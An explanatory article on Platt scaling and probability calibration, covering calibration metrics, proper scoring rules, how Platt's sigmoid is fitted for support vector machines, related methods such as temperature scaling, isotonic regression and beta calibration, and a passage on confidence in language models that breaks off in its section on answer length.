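# Platt scaling and the calibration of probabilities from classifiers and large language models

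## What a calibrated probability is and how it is measured

Platt scaling turns the raw output of a classifier into a probability. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. It usually gives each answer a numerical score, which is higher when the input fits that answer better. John Platt published the method in 1999 for one family of classifiers, support vector machines, and engineers now apply it to many other systems, including large language models. Platt scaling is a form of recalibration, which means it adjusts the scores without changing the trained model.

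Some classifier scores are not probabilities. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary, and its score is the signed distance from that boundary (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021, *Classifier Calibration*), so a score of 2.3 cannot be read as a probability. Other classifiers output numbers between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities but can be badly off. *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, describes two opposite cases. Naive Bayes treats every feature of the input as separate evidence, so it tends to push its numbers towards 0 or 1 when some features repeat each other. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees and rarely gets close to 0 or 1, because a few trees that vote differently move the average away from those extremes.

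### Calibration

What makes a score readable as a probability is its agreement with how often things turn out that way. This agreement is calibration. Of all the answers to which a model gives a confidence of 0.7, about 70% should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

The bar means "given that", so the left side is the share of right answers among those with confidence p.

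The idea comes from weather forecasting and predates machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into bands and counts how often it rained in each. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40 and 49%, and on 7 of the 31 occasions (23%) when it was between 20 and 29%. The forecasts in the first band were somewhat too low, and those in the second were about right. Nobody could have learned this from a single forecast, because a 45% chance of rain is compatible with either a wet or a dry day.

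With more than two classes, the condition above concerns only the model's answer, normally the class with the highest probability, and ignores the probabilities of the other classes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of two models that assign the same probability to a camera image containing no creature, while one puts most of the remaining probability on a person and the other on an animal. A self-driving car might need to treat those cases differently.

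### Acting on a probability

Calibration matters most when someone has to act on the probability. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 4 and a missed case a loss of 1. If the probability of a real case is p, raising the alarm has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − p), and staying quiet has an expected loss of p. Raising the alarm therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.8. If the losses change, the threshold can be recalculated without retraining the classifier, but the calculation is valid only if p is calibrated.

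The same arithmetic can decide whether a language model should answer a question or abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points for an announced threshold t. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each answer in a batch, but only 80% are right. Because 0.95 is above the threshold, the model answers and earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point per question, when abstaining would have earned 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale (1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one) and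 warns that such a rule creates an incentive but doesn't give the model knowledge of p.

Developers seldom publish the figures a user would need to judge a model's calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

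### Ranking

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. In another of Pavlovic's examples, seven of ten pictures show cats, and the model answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. This confidence matches the base rate, the share of all its answers that are correct. But because it is the same for every picture, it can't be used to identify the three wrong answers.

For that, right answers must tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"): the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5, which is also what the all-cats model gets. Here are ten invented answers, ordered by confidence:

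| Confidence | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/24, or 0.67.

AUROC varies a good deal with the subject. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, asked three open reasoning models to give a confidence with each answer. The average AUROC was 0.79 on business questions and 0.57 on law, where the stated confidences were hardly better than chance at picking out the mistakes.

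AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.67, whatever happened to calibration. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) includes the proposition that passing all scores through one curve that never falls cannot improve AUROC. Platt's curve, when it rises, keeps the ranking unchanged, so if a model's scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones, Platt scaling will not fix that.

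Ranking matters when a system keeps its more confident answers and withholds the others. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) pairs it with selective risk, the average error on those answers. With a threshold of 0.65, the table above gives a coverage of 50%, and four of the five accepted answers are right. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that keeping fewer answers typically means fewer errors among them. This is not guaranteed, since raising the threshold to 0.88 cuts coverage to 20% but also lowers accuracy to 50%, because one of the two most confident answers is wrong.

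### Log-odds and the sigmoid

Probabilities are awkward things to correct directly. Add 0.2 to 0.9 and the result is 1.1, which means nothing. The way round this is to work with log-odds, also called the logit:

log-odds(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here and below, log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 has even odds, so its log-odds are 0. A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20. The log-odds are 4.60 for 0.99 and −2.20 for 0.1. Log-odds can be any real number, and the same change in probability changes them more near 0 or 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50.

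The sigmoid function leads back from log-odds to probability:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function maps 0 to 0.5, 1 to 0.73 and −3 to 0.05. Platt scaling has the form sigmoid(a × score + b), with the slope a and intercept b chosen to fit answers whose outcomes are known. If the score is a log-odds, a slope of 0.5 with an intercept of 0 changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.91 and 0.9 to 0.75, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. A slope of 1 with an intercept of −1 lowers every probability, for example from 0.9 to 0.77 and from 0.5 to 0.27.

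*A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) corrects yes-or-no forecasts by applying a linear function to their log-odds. It notes that this correction cannot change a forecast of exactly 0 or 1, because the log-odds are infinite.

### Log loss and the Brier score

There are two standard ways to grade a probability p against an outcome y (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). In both, a model's grade is the average over its answers, and lower is better.

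Log loss = −log(p) if the answer was right, −log(1 − p) if it was wrong

Brier score = (p − y)²

If a classifier assigns its answer a probability of 0.9 and the answer is right, the log loss is 0.11 and the Brier score is 0.01. If the answer is wrong, they are 2.30 and 0.81. For a wrong answer at 0.99, they are 4.61 and 0.98. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when a wrong answer is assigned a probability of 1. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, considers this a serious drawback when some labels are wrong, because one wrong label can dominate the average.

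Glenn Brier, who introduced his score for weather forecasts in 1950, wanted a grade that a forecaster could not improve by reporting anything other than an honest estimate. The algebra is short. Let the true chance be q and the reported one p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If the true probability is q and the reported probability is p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. A report that is off by ε therefore raises the expected score by ε², whatever the value of q, as Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. The expected log loss is −q log(p) − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, where the expected loss is lowest. Statisticians call scoring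 rules strictly proper when only the true probability gives the best expected score.

Some simple scoring rules lack this property and reward exaggeration. One example is the absolute difference between p and y, where lower is better. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.42, but reporting 1 gives 0.30. Under the Brier score, the honest report does better, with an expected score of 0.21 compared with 0.30 for reporting 1.

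Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. For example, the forecasts for the ten answers above have a Brier score of 0.234, slightly better than the 0.240 from giving every answer the base rate of 0.6, but their log loss is 0.679, slightly worse than the 0.673 for the base rate.

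Neither score measures calibration alone, because both also improve when a model separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. According to scikit-learn's manual, a model with a lower Brier score may be less well calibrated than one with a higher score. The Brier score also depends on the base rate in the data. A model that predicts the base rate q for every case gets a score of q(1 − q), a formula that *PredictaBoard* (2025) also uses to show how the scale shifts between datasets. For an event that happens one time in ten, this score is 0.09, which looks excellent even though the model has no skill.

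ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, set a baseline of this kind. They put 200 four-choice questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a percentage with each answer. Guessing at random and reporting 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. The paper also argues that accuracy and calibration come apart because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That is thin evidence, since it shared the lowest reported Brier score, 0.103, with Claude Opus 4.6. The five models below the baseline make the point better.

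### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Measuring calibration by itself requires comparing confidence with frequency across several answers at the same confidence. Scores with many decimals rarely repeat, so evaluators group answers with similar confidence into bins, as in the rain table of 1920.

A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Some older diagrams place each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the mean confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can shift a point by up to half the bin's width and make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

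Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

N is the number of all answers and n_b the number in bin b. Take the ten answers again and cut the scale at 0.5:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
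|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. In the diagram, the lower bin would be above the diagonal and the upper bin below it, so the confidences are too extreme at both ends. The ECE does not show this because it uses the absolute value of each gap. It also gives the all-cats model a perfect 0, which is a reason to report it with the AUROC or the Brier score.

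The two bins in the table are equal-width, so each covers the same range of confidence. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. Grouping the same ten answers into the five with the lowest confidence and the five with the highest gives an ECE of 0.04, so ECE depends on the bins as well as on the model. Equal-width bins can end up almost empty, which makes their accuracy mostly a matter of luck. Lane notes that equal-count bins can become so wide where answers are sparse that they hide real differences within them.

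### Confidence from a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A token probability is the probability of a particular next token given all the text before it. Multiplying the token probabilities in an answer gives the probability of the whole sequence, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. Because longer answers get smaller products, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.87. A model can also be asked for its stated confidence, which it writes as part of its reply, for example as "80%". Stated confidence is available even when a company does not give access to token probabilities, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues say is often the case. Studies disagree on which of the two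 is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

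## Support vector machines: how Platt's curve is fitted

A support vector machine gives each input a score f, its signed distance from the boundary between two classes. The sign of f gives the predicted class. Predictions are more reliable for inputs far from the boundary, because a small change can move a nearby input to the other side, but training does not determine how much more reliable they are. A score of 2 might correspond to a 75% chance of the positive class in one application and a 99% chance in another.

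This is a problem when the classifier is one part of a larger system. Lecture slides on Platt's chapter, *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, give the example of speech recognition, where a program combines the results for single sounds to guess a whole word. Combining them only makes sense if they share a scale.

Kernel logistic regression, a close relative of the support vector machine, already offered a way to obtain probabilities. It minimises log loss during training, so its output converts directly into a probability. A support vector machine computes its score from a small number of training examples, called the support vectors. Kernel logistic regression typically needs all the training examples, as Rüping (2004) points out in *A Simple Method For Estimating Conditional Probabilities For SVMs*, which makes it much slower.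 Platt (1999) therefore left the training of the support vector machine unchanged and then used a curve with two parameters to turn the score into a probability.

### The curve and when it is exactly right

Platt wrote the curve as

P(y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B))

where y = 1 means that the input belongs to the positive class. This is the same as sigmoid(a × f + b) with a = −A and b = −B. In Platt's notation A is normally negative, so anyone copying parameters between programs has to check the signs. The probability is 0.5 at f = −b/a, where the curve is steepest.

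Taking the log-odds of both sides leaves a × f + b. The curve is therefore exactly right when the log-odds of the positive class rise in a straight line with the score. Bayes' rule shows what this requires:

log-odds(y = 1 | f) = log(p(f | positive) / p(f | negative)) + log(share of positives / share of negatives)

The density p(f | positive) is how common the score f is among positive examples. The last term is the same for every score and only moves the intercept, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities has to be a straight line in f.

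Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, prove that this is the case when the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and both distributions have the same variance. Let the means be m₁ for positives and m₀ for negatives, and the variance v. Then

log(p(f | positive) / p(f | negative)) = ((f − m₀)² − (f − m₁)²) / (2v) = ((m₁ − m₀) / v) × (f − (m₁ + m₀)/2)

The f² terms cancel because both are divided by the same variance. The slope is the distance between the means divided by the variance. With means of 1 and −1, a variance of 1 and equally common classes, the slope is 2 and the intercept is 0. A score of 0.5 then gives a probability of 0.73. If there are 8 positives for every 18 negatives, the intercept falls to log(8/18) = −0.81, and the same score gives 0.55.

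With unequal variances the f² terms remain, and the probability can fall as the score rises. If the two means stay the same and the classes are still equally common, but the negatives have a variance of 4, a score of 1 gives a probability of 0.77 and a score of 5 gives 0.06. This happens because the widely scattered negatives are more likely than the positives to produce a very high score. Before Platt, some researchers fitted a separate normal distribution to each class, and the lecture slides list this reversal as one of the faults of their approach. Platt fitted the sigmoid directly, which prevents the reversal as long as the slope is positive.

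Normal distributions are sufficient but not necessary. The scores Platt looked at were far from normal, and their densities looked more like exponentials. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so the log ratio of two exponentials is a straight line too. Kull and colleagues point out that, more generally, only the ratio of the two densities has to behave like that of two equal-variance normals. For classifiers that score an input by a weighted sum of many features, *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) identifies conditions under which Platt scaling becomes well calibrated as the held-out data grow.

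Rüping describes a different problem, in the score itself. Training a support vector machine penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, with a score between −1 and 1. Correct examples beyond that margin incur no penalty, so nothing in training pushes safer examples towards more extreme scores. Rüping illustrates this with a single feature x that is normally distributed around 0 for negatives and around 2 for positives, both with variance 1. By the formula above, the true log-odds are 2x − 2, which keep rising with x. The machine's score gives the right boundary, at x = 1, but is nearly flat beyond the margin. A curve applied to that score therefore gives all the inputs beyond the margin on the same side about the same probability, whatever its slope and intercept.

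### Fitting the slope and intercept

Fitting the curve requires scores for examples whose classes are known. The examples used to train the machine are a bad choice because training pushes their scores out to the margin. Many end up at exactly 1 or −1, which is unlikely to happen with new inputs. A flexible machine may also separate its training examples perfectly, even though it will make mistakes on new ones. A curve fitted to such scores is too steep and gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

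Platt's remedy was to use scores from examples that the machine was not trained on. One way is to hold out 30% of the data as a calibration set, which leaves less for training. The other is three-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into three parts, trains a machine on each pair of parts, and uses it to score the remaining part. Every example then has a score from a machine trained without it, so the curve can be fitted to all of them. Platt's approach also allows a final machine trained on all the data, but the curve then comes from machines trained on only two thirds of it. scikit-learn offers this as an option. By default, it keeps each classifier trained on part of the data, fits a separate curve to each, and averages their probabilities, which takes longer to run but tends to be slightly more accurate.

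The next step changes the labels. An ordinary fit would aim for a probability of 1 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one. Platt used slightly softer targets:

t₊ = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for positives, t₋ = 1 / (N₋ + 2) for negatives

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples in the calibration set. With 8 positives and 18 negatives, the targets are 9/10 = 0.90 and 1/20 = 0.05. With 1,000 positives, the upper target is 0.999, so the change matters mainly when data are scarce.

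*Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) explains the formulas as an application of Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. If every value between 0 and 1 is at first equally plausible as the chance that an example of a certain kind is positive, then after eight examples, all positive, the expected value of that chance is 9/10. It is high because eight positives out of eight are good evidence for a high probability, but it stays below 1 because they don't prove that the ninth example will be positive.

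The last step is to choose A and B so that they minimise the log loss against these targets:

F(A, B) = −Σ [t × log(p) + (1 − t) × log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the calibration set, p is the probability from the curve, and t is the target. For one positive example with a target of 0.90, the loss is 0.44 at p = 0.70, 0.33 at p = 0.90 and 0.47 at p = 0.99. The loss rises when p goes past the target, even though the example is positive.

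A small invented case can be solved by hand. Suppose that the 26 calibration examples have only two different scores:

| Score | Positives | Negatives | Share positive | Mean target | Log-odds of mean target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.645 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 1 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.103 | −2.16 |

With two parameters and two scores, the curve can pass exactly through both mean targets, which minimizes the loss. So a + b = 0.60 and −a + b = −2.16, which gives a = 1.38 and b = −0.78. Targets of 1 and 0 would give a steeper curve, with a = 1.78 and b = −0.93. The difference is most visible outside the range of the data, where a score of 2.3 gets a probability of 0.92 with the softened targets and 0.96 without them.

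The fit also moves the decision threshold from a score of 0, which the SVM uses, to 0.57, where the curve reaches a probability of 0.5. The curve gives a score of 0 a probability of only 0.31.

Softened targets also keep the slope finite when all positives in the calibration set score higher than all negatives. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve would always have a lower loss in this case, so the slope would grow without limit. Targets of 0.90 and 0.05 prevent this because the loss rises when the curve gets too steep.

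### Repairing the algorithm

Real scores seldom repeat, so a computer has to search for A and B. Platt published pseudo-code for the search, and *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) corrected several faults in it.

One was a bug in the pseudo-code, which used the last example's target for every example when it calculated the loss for a new pair of parameters. Another was in the search method, Levenberg–Marquardt, which tries a step and then allows a larger or smaller one next, depending on whether the loss fell. Platt's simple rule for adjusting the steps is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

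There were numerical problems too. With A = −64, B = 0 and a score of 1, p is so close to 1 that a computer working in ordinary double precision stores 1 − p as zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the pseudo-code dealt with this by using −200 instead. Lin and colleagues rewrote the loss so that 1 − p never appears:

loss for one example = t × (A × f + B) + log(1 + exp(−(A × f + B)))

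This is algebraically the same, but the argument of the logarithm is always at least 1. When A × f + B is negative, the program uses an equivalent form, (t − 1) × (A × f + B) + log(1 + exp(A × f + B)), so that it never computes the exponential of a large positive number.

Lin and colleagues also proved that F is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. That makes Newton's method a natural choice. It starts from a flat curve with A = 0 and B = log((N₋ + 1)/(N₊ + 1)), which for 8 positives and 18 negatives gives every example a probability of 0.32. At each step it uses the slope and curvature of F to estimate where the minimum is. If moving there does not lower F enough, it tries half the distance, then a quarter, and so on. Lin and colleagues prove that this always converges to a best solution.

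To measure the effect, they fixed the bug in Platt's code and compared it with the new algorithm on 110 fitting problems from each of two data sets. On sonar signals, both reached an average loss of 107.78. On the shuttle data, Platt's version averaged 589 overflow errors per problem and a loss of 158.62, while the new algorithm had no errors and an average loss of 157.83. The losses differ by only half a percent, so results from the older search are not necessarily far off, but on some problems it stopped at a poor solution. The new algorithm has been part of LIBSVM, a widely used program for support vector machines, since version 2.6.

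At the minimum of F, both components of the gradient are zero. One of them is the sum of t − p over all examples, so the average probability from the fitted curve equals the average target, which is close to the base rate. In the example above, the average target is 0.312 and the base rate is 0.308. Platt scaling therefore gets the average probability about right on the calibration set even when the sigmoid is the wrong shape, though the individual probabilities are then too high at some scores and too low at others.

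### How good the probabilities were

Platt compared the support vector machine plus sigmoid with a kernel method trained directly for likelihood, measuring classification error and the likelihood of the true classes on three data sets of the kind used in data mining. The two methods gave probabilities of comparable quality, and neither was better overall. This was a good result for the support vector machine plus sigmoid, which needs less computation and keeps the machine's sparseness. According to the lecture slides, adding the sigmoid often improved the machine's classifications as well, which is possible because the curve can move the decision threshold away from a score of 0.

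Rüping ran a similar comparison on 11 data sets rather than three, including insurance, intensive-care and direct-mail data, with kernel logistic regression as the baseline. With straight boundaries only, Platt's method had a mean squared error of 0.0912, compared with 0.1000 for kernel logistic regression, but their average ranks across the data sets were the same. With a kernel that allows curved boundaries, kernel logistic regression did better, at 0.0748 compared with 0.0770. A significance test on the log loss rejected an advantage for Platt's method on six of the 11 data sets, and an advantage for kernel logistic regression on none. Overall, Platt's shortcut gave slightly less accurate probabilities than kernel logistic regression.

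Rüping's results also suggest that the exact shape of the curve matters less than one might think. A crude alternative uses a straight line from 0 to 1 for scores between −1 and 1 and, for all scores beyond the margin, the share of positives found there. Its error was 0.0933 in the first setting, close to that of Platt's method, and 0.0904 in the second, where it was clearly worse.

### When the score is already a probability

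Many classifiers and language models produce numbers between 0 and 1, and Platt's formula can take such a number, p, directly as its score. If the numbers are already perfectly calibrated, the best correction is to leave them alone, but no sigmoid of a × p + b leaves every p unchanged. With a = 4 and b = −2, for example, the curve has the right value and gradient at 0.5, but it turns 0 into 0.12 and 1 into 0.88. Kull and colleagues warn that Platt scaling can in this way miscalibrate a classifier that was already calibrated.

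The solution is to convert the probability to log-odds first:

new p = sigmoid(a × log-odds(p) + b)

Now a = 1 and b = 0 leave every probability unchanged, which is the reason given for this choice in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026). A slope below 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, a slope above 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1, and the intercept moves all of them up or down. Here is the map with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5:

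| Original probability | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2.20 | −1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 2.94 |
| 0.5 × log-odds − 0.5 | −1.60 | −1.00 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| New probability | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Everything above 0.27 goes down and everything below it goes up, but the order stays the same, as it does for any positive slope. If score s is higher than score r, then a × s + b is higher than a × r + b, and because the sigmoid always rises, the first probability is higher too. Equal scores stay equal. AUROC does not change because no pair of a right and a wrong answer changes its order.

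A negative slope would reverse the order of every pair of scores and turn an AUROC of 0.67 into 0.33. The fitted slope can be negative when the calibration set is small and the scores barely distinguish the classes. Some programs rule out a negative slope. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026), for example, replaces the slope with exp(α), which is positive for any α, and fits α instead.

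Decisions at a fixed threshold can change even though the ranking does not. In the table, 0.60 becomes 0.43. If these are probabilities that an email is spam, a filter that blocks emails above 0.5 will now let this one through, along with every other email whose original probability was between 0.50 and 0.73. That is an improvement if the new probabilities are better calibrated. Someone who wants to keep the old decisions can apply the curve to the threshold too, which moves it from 0.50 to 0.38.

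### Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature, and has no intercept. It is Platt scaling on log-odds with a = 1/T and b = 0. At T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. A probability of 0.5 never changes, so temperature scaling cannot move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. This is a serious limitation for a model that is confident and mostly wrong.

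Temperature scaling extends easily to many classes. A neural network computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by T before this conversion. The class with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Platt scaling needs a separate curve for each class, and the resulting probabilities must then be rescaled to add up to 1. Temperature scaling came into wide use after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that the networks of their day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and compared several corrections on image and document classifiers.

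**Isotonic regression** replaces the sigmoid with the curve that has the smallest squared error among all curves that never fall. This curve is a staircase. The usual algorithm sorts the examples by score and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own step. Wherever a step is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two into one step at the average of their outcomes, and repeats this until no step goes down.

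For the ten invented answers that had an AUROC of 0.67, with 1 for a right answer, the algorithm gives this staircase:

| Confidence | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Isotonic | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The staircase can follow any rising pattern, but here it gives probabilities of 0 and 1 based on one answer each. One wrong answer at 0.95 in new data would make the log loss infinite. The flat steps also turn ordered pairs into ties, so isotonic regression can change AUROC. On these ten answers AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.77, but only because the curve is tested on the answers it was fitted to. On new answers, a flat step loses ranking information wherever higher scores mean more right answers. The staircase has few distinct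 values, so its remaining calibration error can be estimated without binning, whereas the smooth output of Platt scaling has to be binned first.

**Beta calibration**, from Kull and colleagues, has three parameters:

new p = sigmoid(a × log(p) − b × log(1 − p) + c)

Its name comes from the beta distribution, a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1, which replaces the normal distribution in the derivation above. When a = b, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on log-odds. When they differ, it can correct one end of the scale and leave the other nearly unchanged. For example, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, 0.10 stays at 0.10 while 0.90 drops to 0.74. Silva Filho and colleagues consider beta calibration a poor choice when the scores need a correction with a complicated shape, and would then use a method without a fixed formula.

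Kull and colleagues also give a case in which the correction is exact. Suppose a naive Bayes classifier sees the same calibrated feature three times and treats the copies as independent evidence. It adds the same log-odds three times, so a true probability of 0.70 comes out as 0.93. Dividing the total by three restores 0.70. Here a = b = 1/3 and c = 0, so Platt scaling on the log-odds or a temperature of 3 would work equally well. Platt scaling on the raw probability could not make this correction, because the required curve is steep at the ends and flat in the middle, the opposite of a sigmoid.

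### Which classifiers benefit

In the best-known test of Platt scaling beyond support vector machines, *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that boosted trees push their scores away from 0 and 1, which gives the reliability diagram a sigmoid shape. Boosted trees add up many decision trees, each trained mainly to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. Naive Bayes has the opposite bias and pushes its scores toward 0 and 1. Neural networks and bagged trees, which average trees trained on random samples of the data, had neither bias.

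A companion paper by the same authors, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (posted online in 2012), gives detailed figures for boosting. They used eight yes-or-no problems, including forest cover, letter recognition, medical data and particle physics, and fitted the curves by three-fold cross-validation, as Platt had. The table shows the average log loss on large test sets. Boosted stumps are the same method with trees that contain only one question.

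| | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.381 |
| Boosted stumps | 0.607 | 0.464 | 0.466 |

Both corrections cut the log loss by more than a fifth. With boosted trees, Platt scaling beat isotonic regression on six of the eight problems, usually by very little. The sigmoid suits boosting because it corrects the sigmoid-shaped distortion that boosting produces.

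They then compared ten learning methods, correcting each with 1,000 held-out examples. Boosted trees, support vector machines, boosted stumps and naive Bayes improved the most. The gain for support vector machines is somewhat overstated, because the uncorrected version only rescaled the scores to fit between 0 and 1, which the researchers call a bad method. Random forests improved a little, bagged trees hardly changed, and neural networks got slightly worse. The researchers point out that a network with a sigmoid at its output already contains a step much like Platt's. The finding about neural networks is now dated, because Guo and colleagues reported twelve years later that larger networks were poorly calibrated. After correction, boosted trees had the best probabilities of all ten methods, although they had been among the methods that needed correction most.

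Isotonic regression had a slight advantage for naive Bayes, single decision trees, bagged trees and a few others, probably because a sigmoid was the wrong shape for them. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set for boosted trees from 32 to 8,192 examples, doubling it each time, with ten trials per problem. Platt scaling had the lower squared error below about 2,000 examples, because isotonic regression fits a step function, which has much more freedom to match noise in the data. Even very small calibration sets were better than no correction. According to scikit-learn, isotonic regression becomes at least as good at roughly 1,000 examples. The threshold depends on how far the true curve is from a sigmoid, so neither number is a general rule.

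Kull and colleagues tested six types of classifier on 41 data sets and found that beta calibration was significantly better than Platt scaling for naive Bayes, logistic regression, neural networks and one of two versions of AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm. The difference was not significant for support vector machines and the other version of AdaBoost, whose scores tend to bunch in the middle. On a set of satellite images, Platt scaling raised AdaBoost's log loss from 0.041 to 0.053. But these experiments applied Platt's sigmoid to the probabilities themselves. Applying it to their log-odds, which the paper treats as beta calibration with a = b, avoids the worst of the problem because it can leave good probabilities unchanged. The full three-parameter version of beta calibration was still the best variant, or not significantly worse than the best, in every setting.

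*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tests a much larger range of classifiers, 21 in all, on tables of data. Platt scaling lowered the log loss by 9.75% on average, but it improved only 49.8% of cases and made about as many worse. The average depends on large gains for badly calibrated classifiers. Beta calibration improved 67.1% of cases and lowered the log loss by 13.7% on average. Some of the strongest classifiers, such as the boosting program CatBoost, usually did better with no correction.

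Part of that harm may come from training on fewer examples rather than from the shape of the curve. Some of the corrected classifiers' training data was held out for calibration, while the uncorrected classifiers trained on all of it. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effect of the correction from that of the smaller training set.

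## Question answering: why the probability of the words is not the chance of being right

Platt scaling needs one score per answer. A boosted tree or a support vector machine gives one directly, but a language model gives a probability for every token it writes. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model, sampling at its normal settings, writes exactly those words, not the chance that the words are true. The two can be close on a multiple-choice question that calls for a single letter. On open questions they differ for several reasons, and Platt scaling, which fits a curve with a slope and an intercept, can correct for only some of them.

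### Length

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. Five tokens at 0.95 each give 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. If both answers are equally likely to be right, the longer one scores much lower only because it has more tokens. Platt's curve takes only this product as input, so it gives the same probability to a long answer that is probably right and a short, doubtful one whenever their products are equal.

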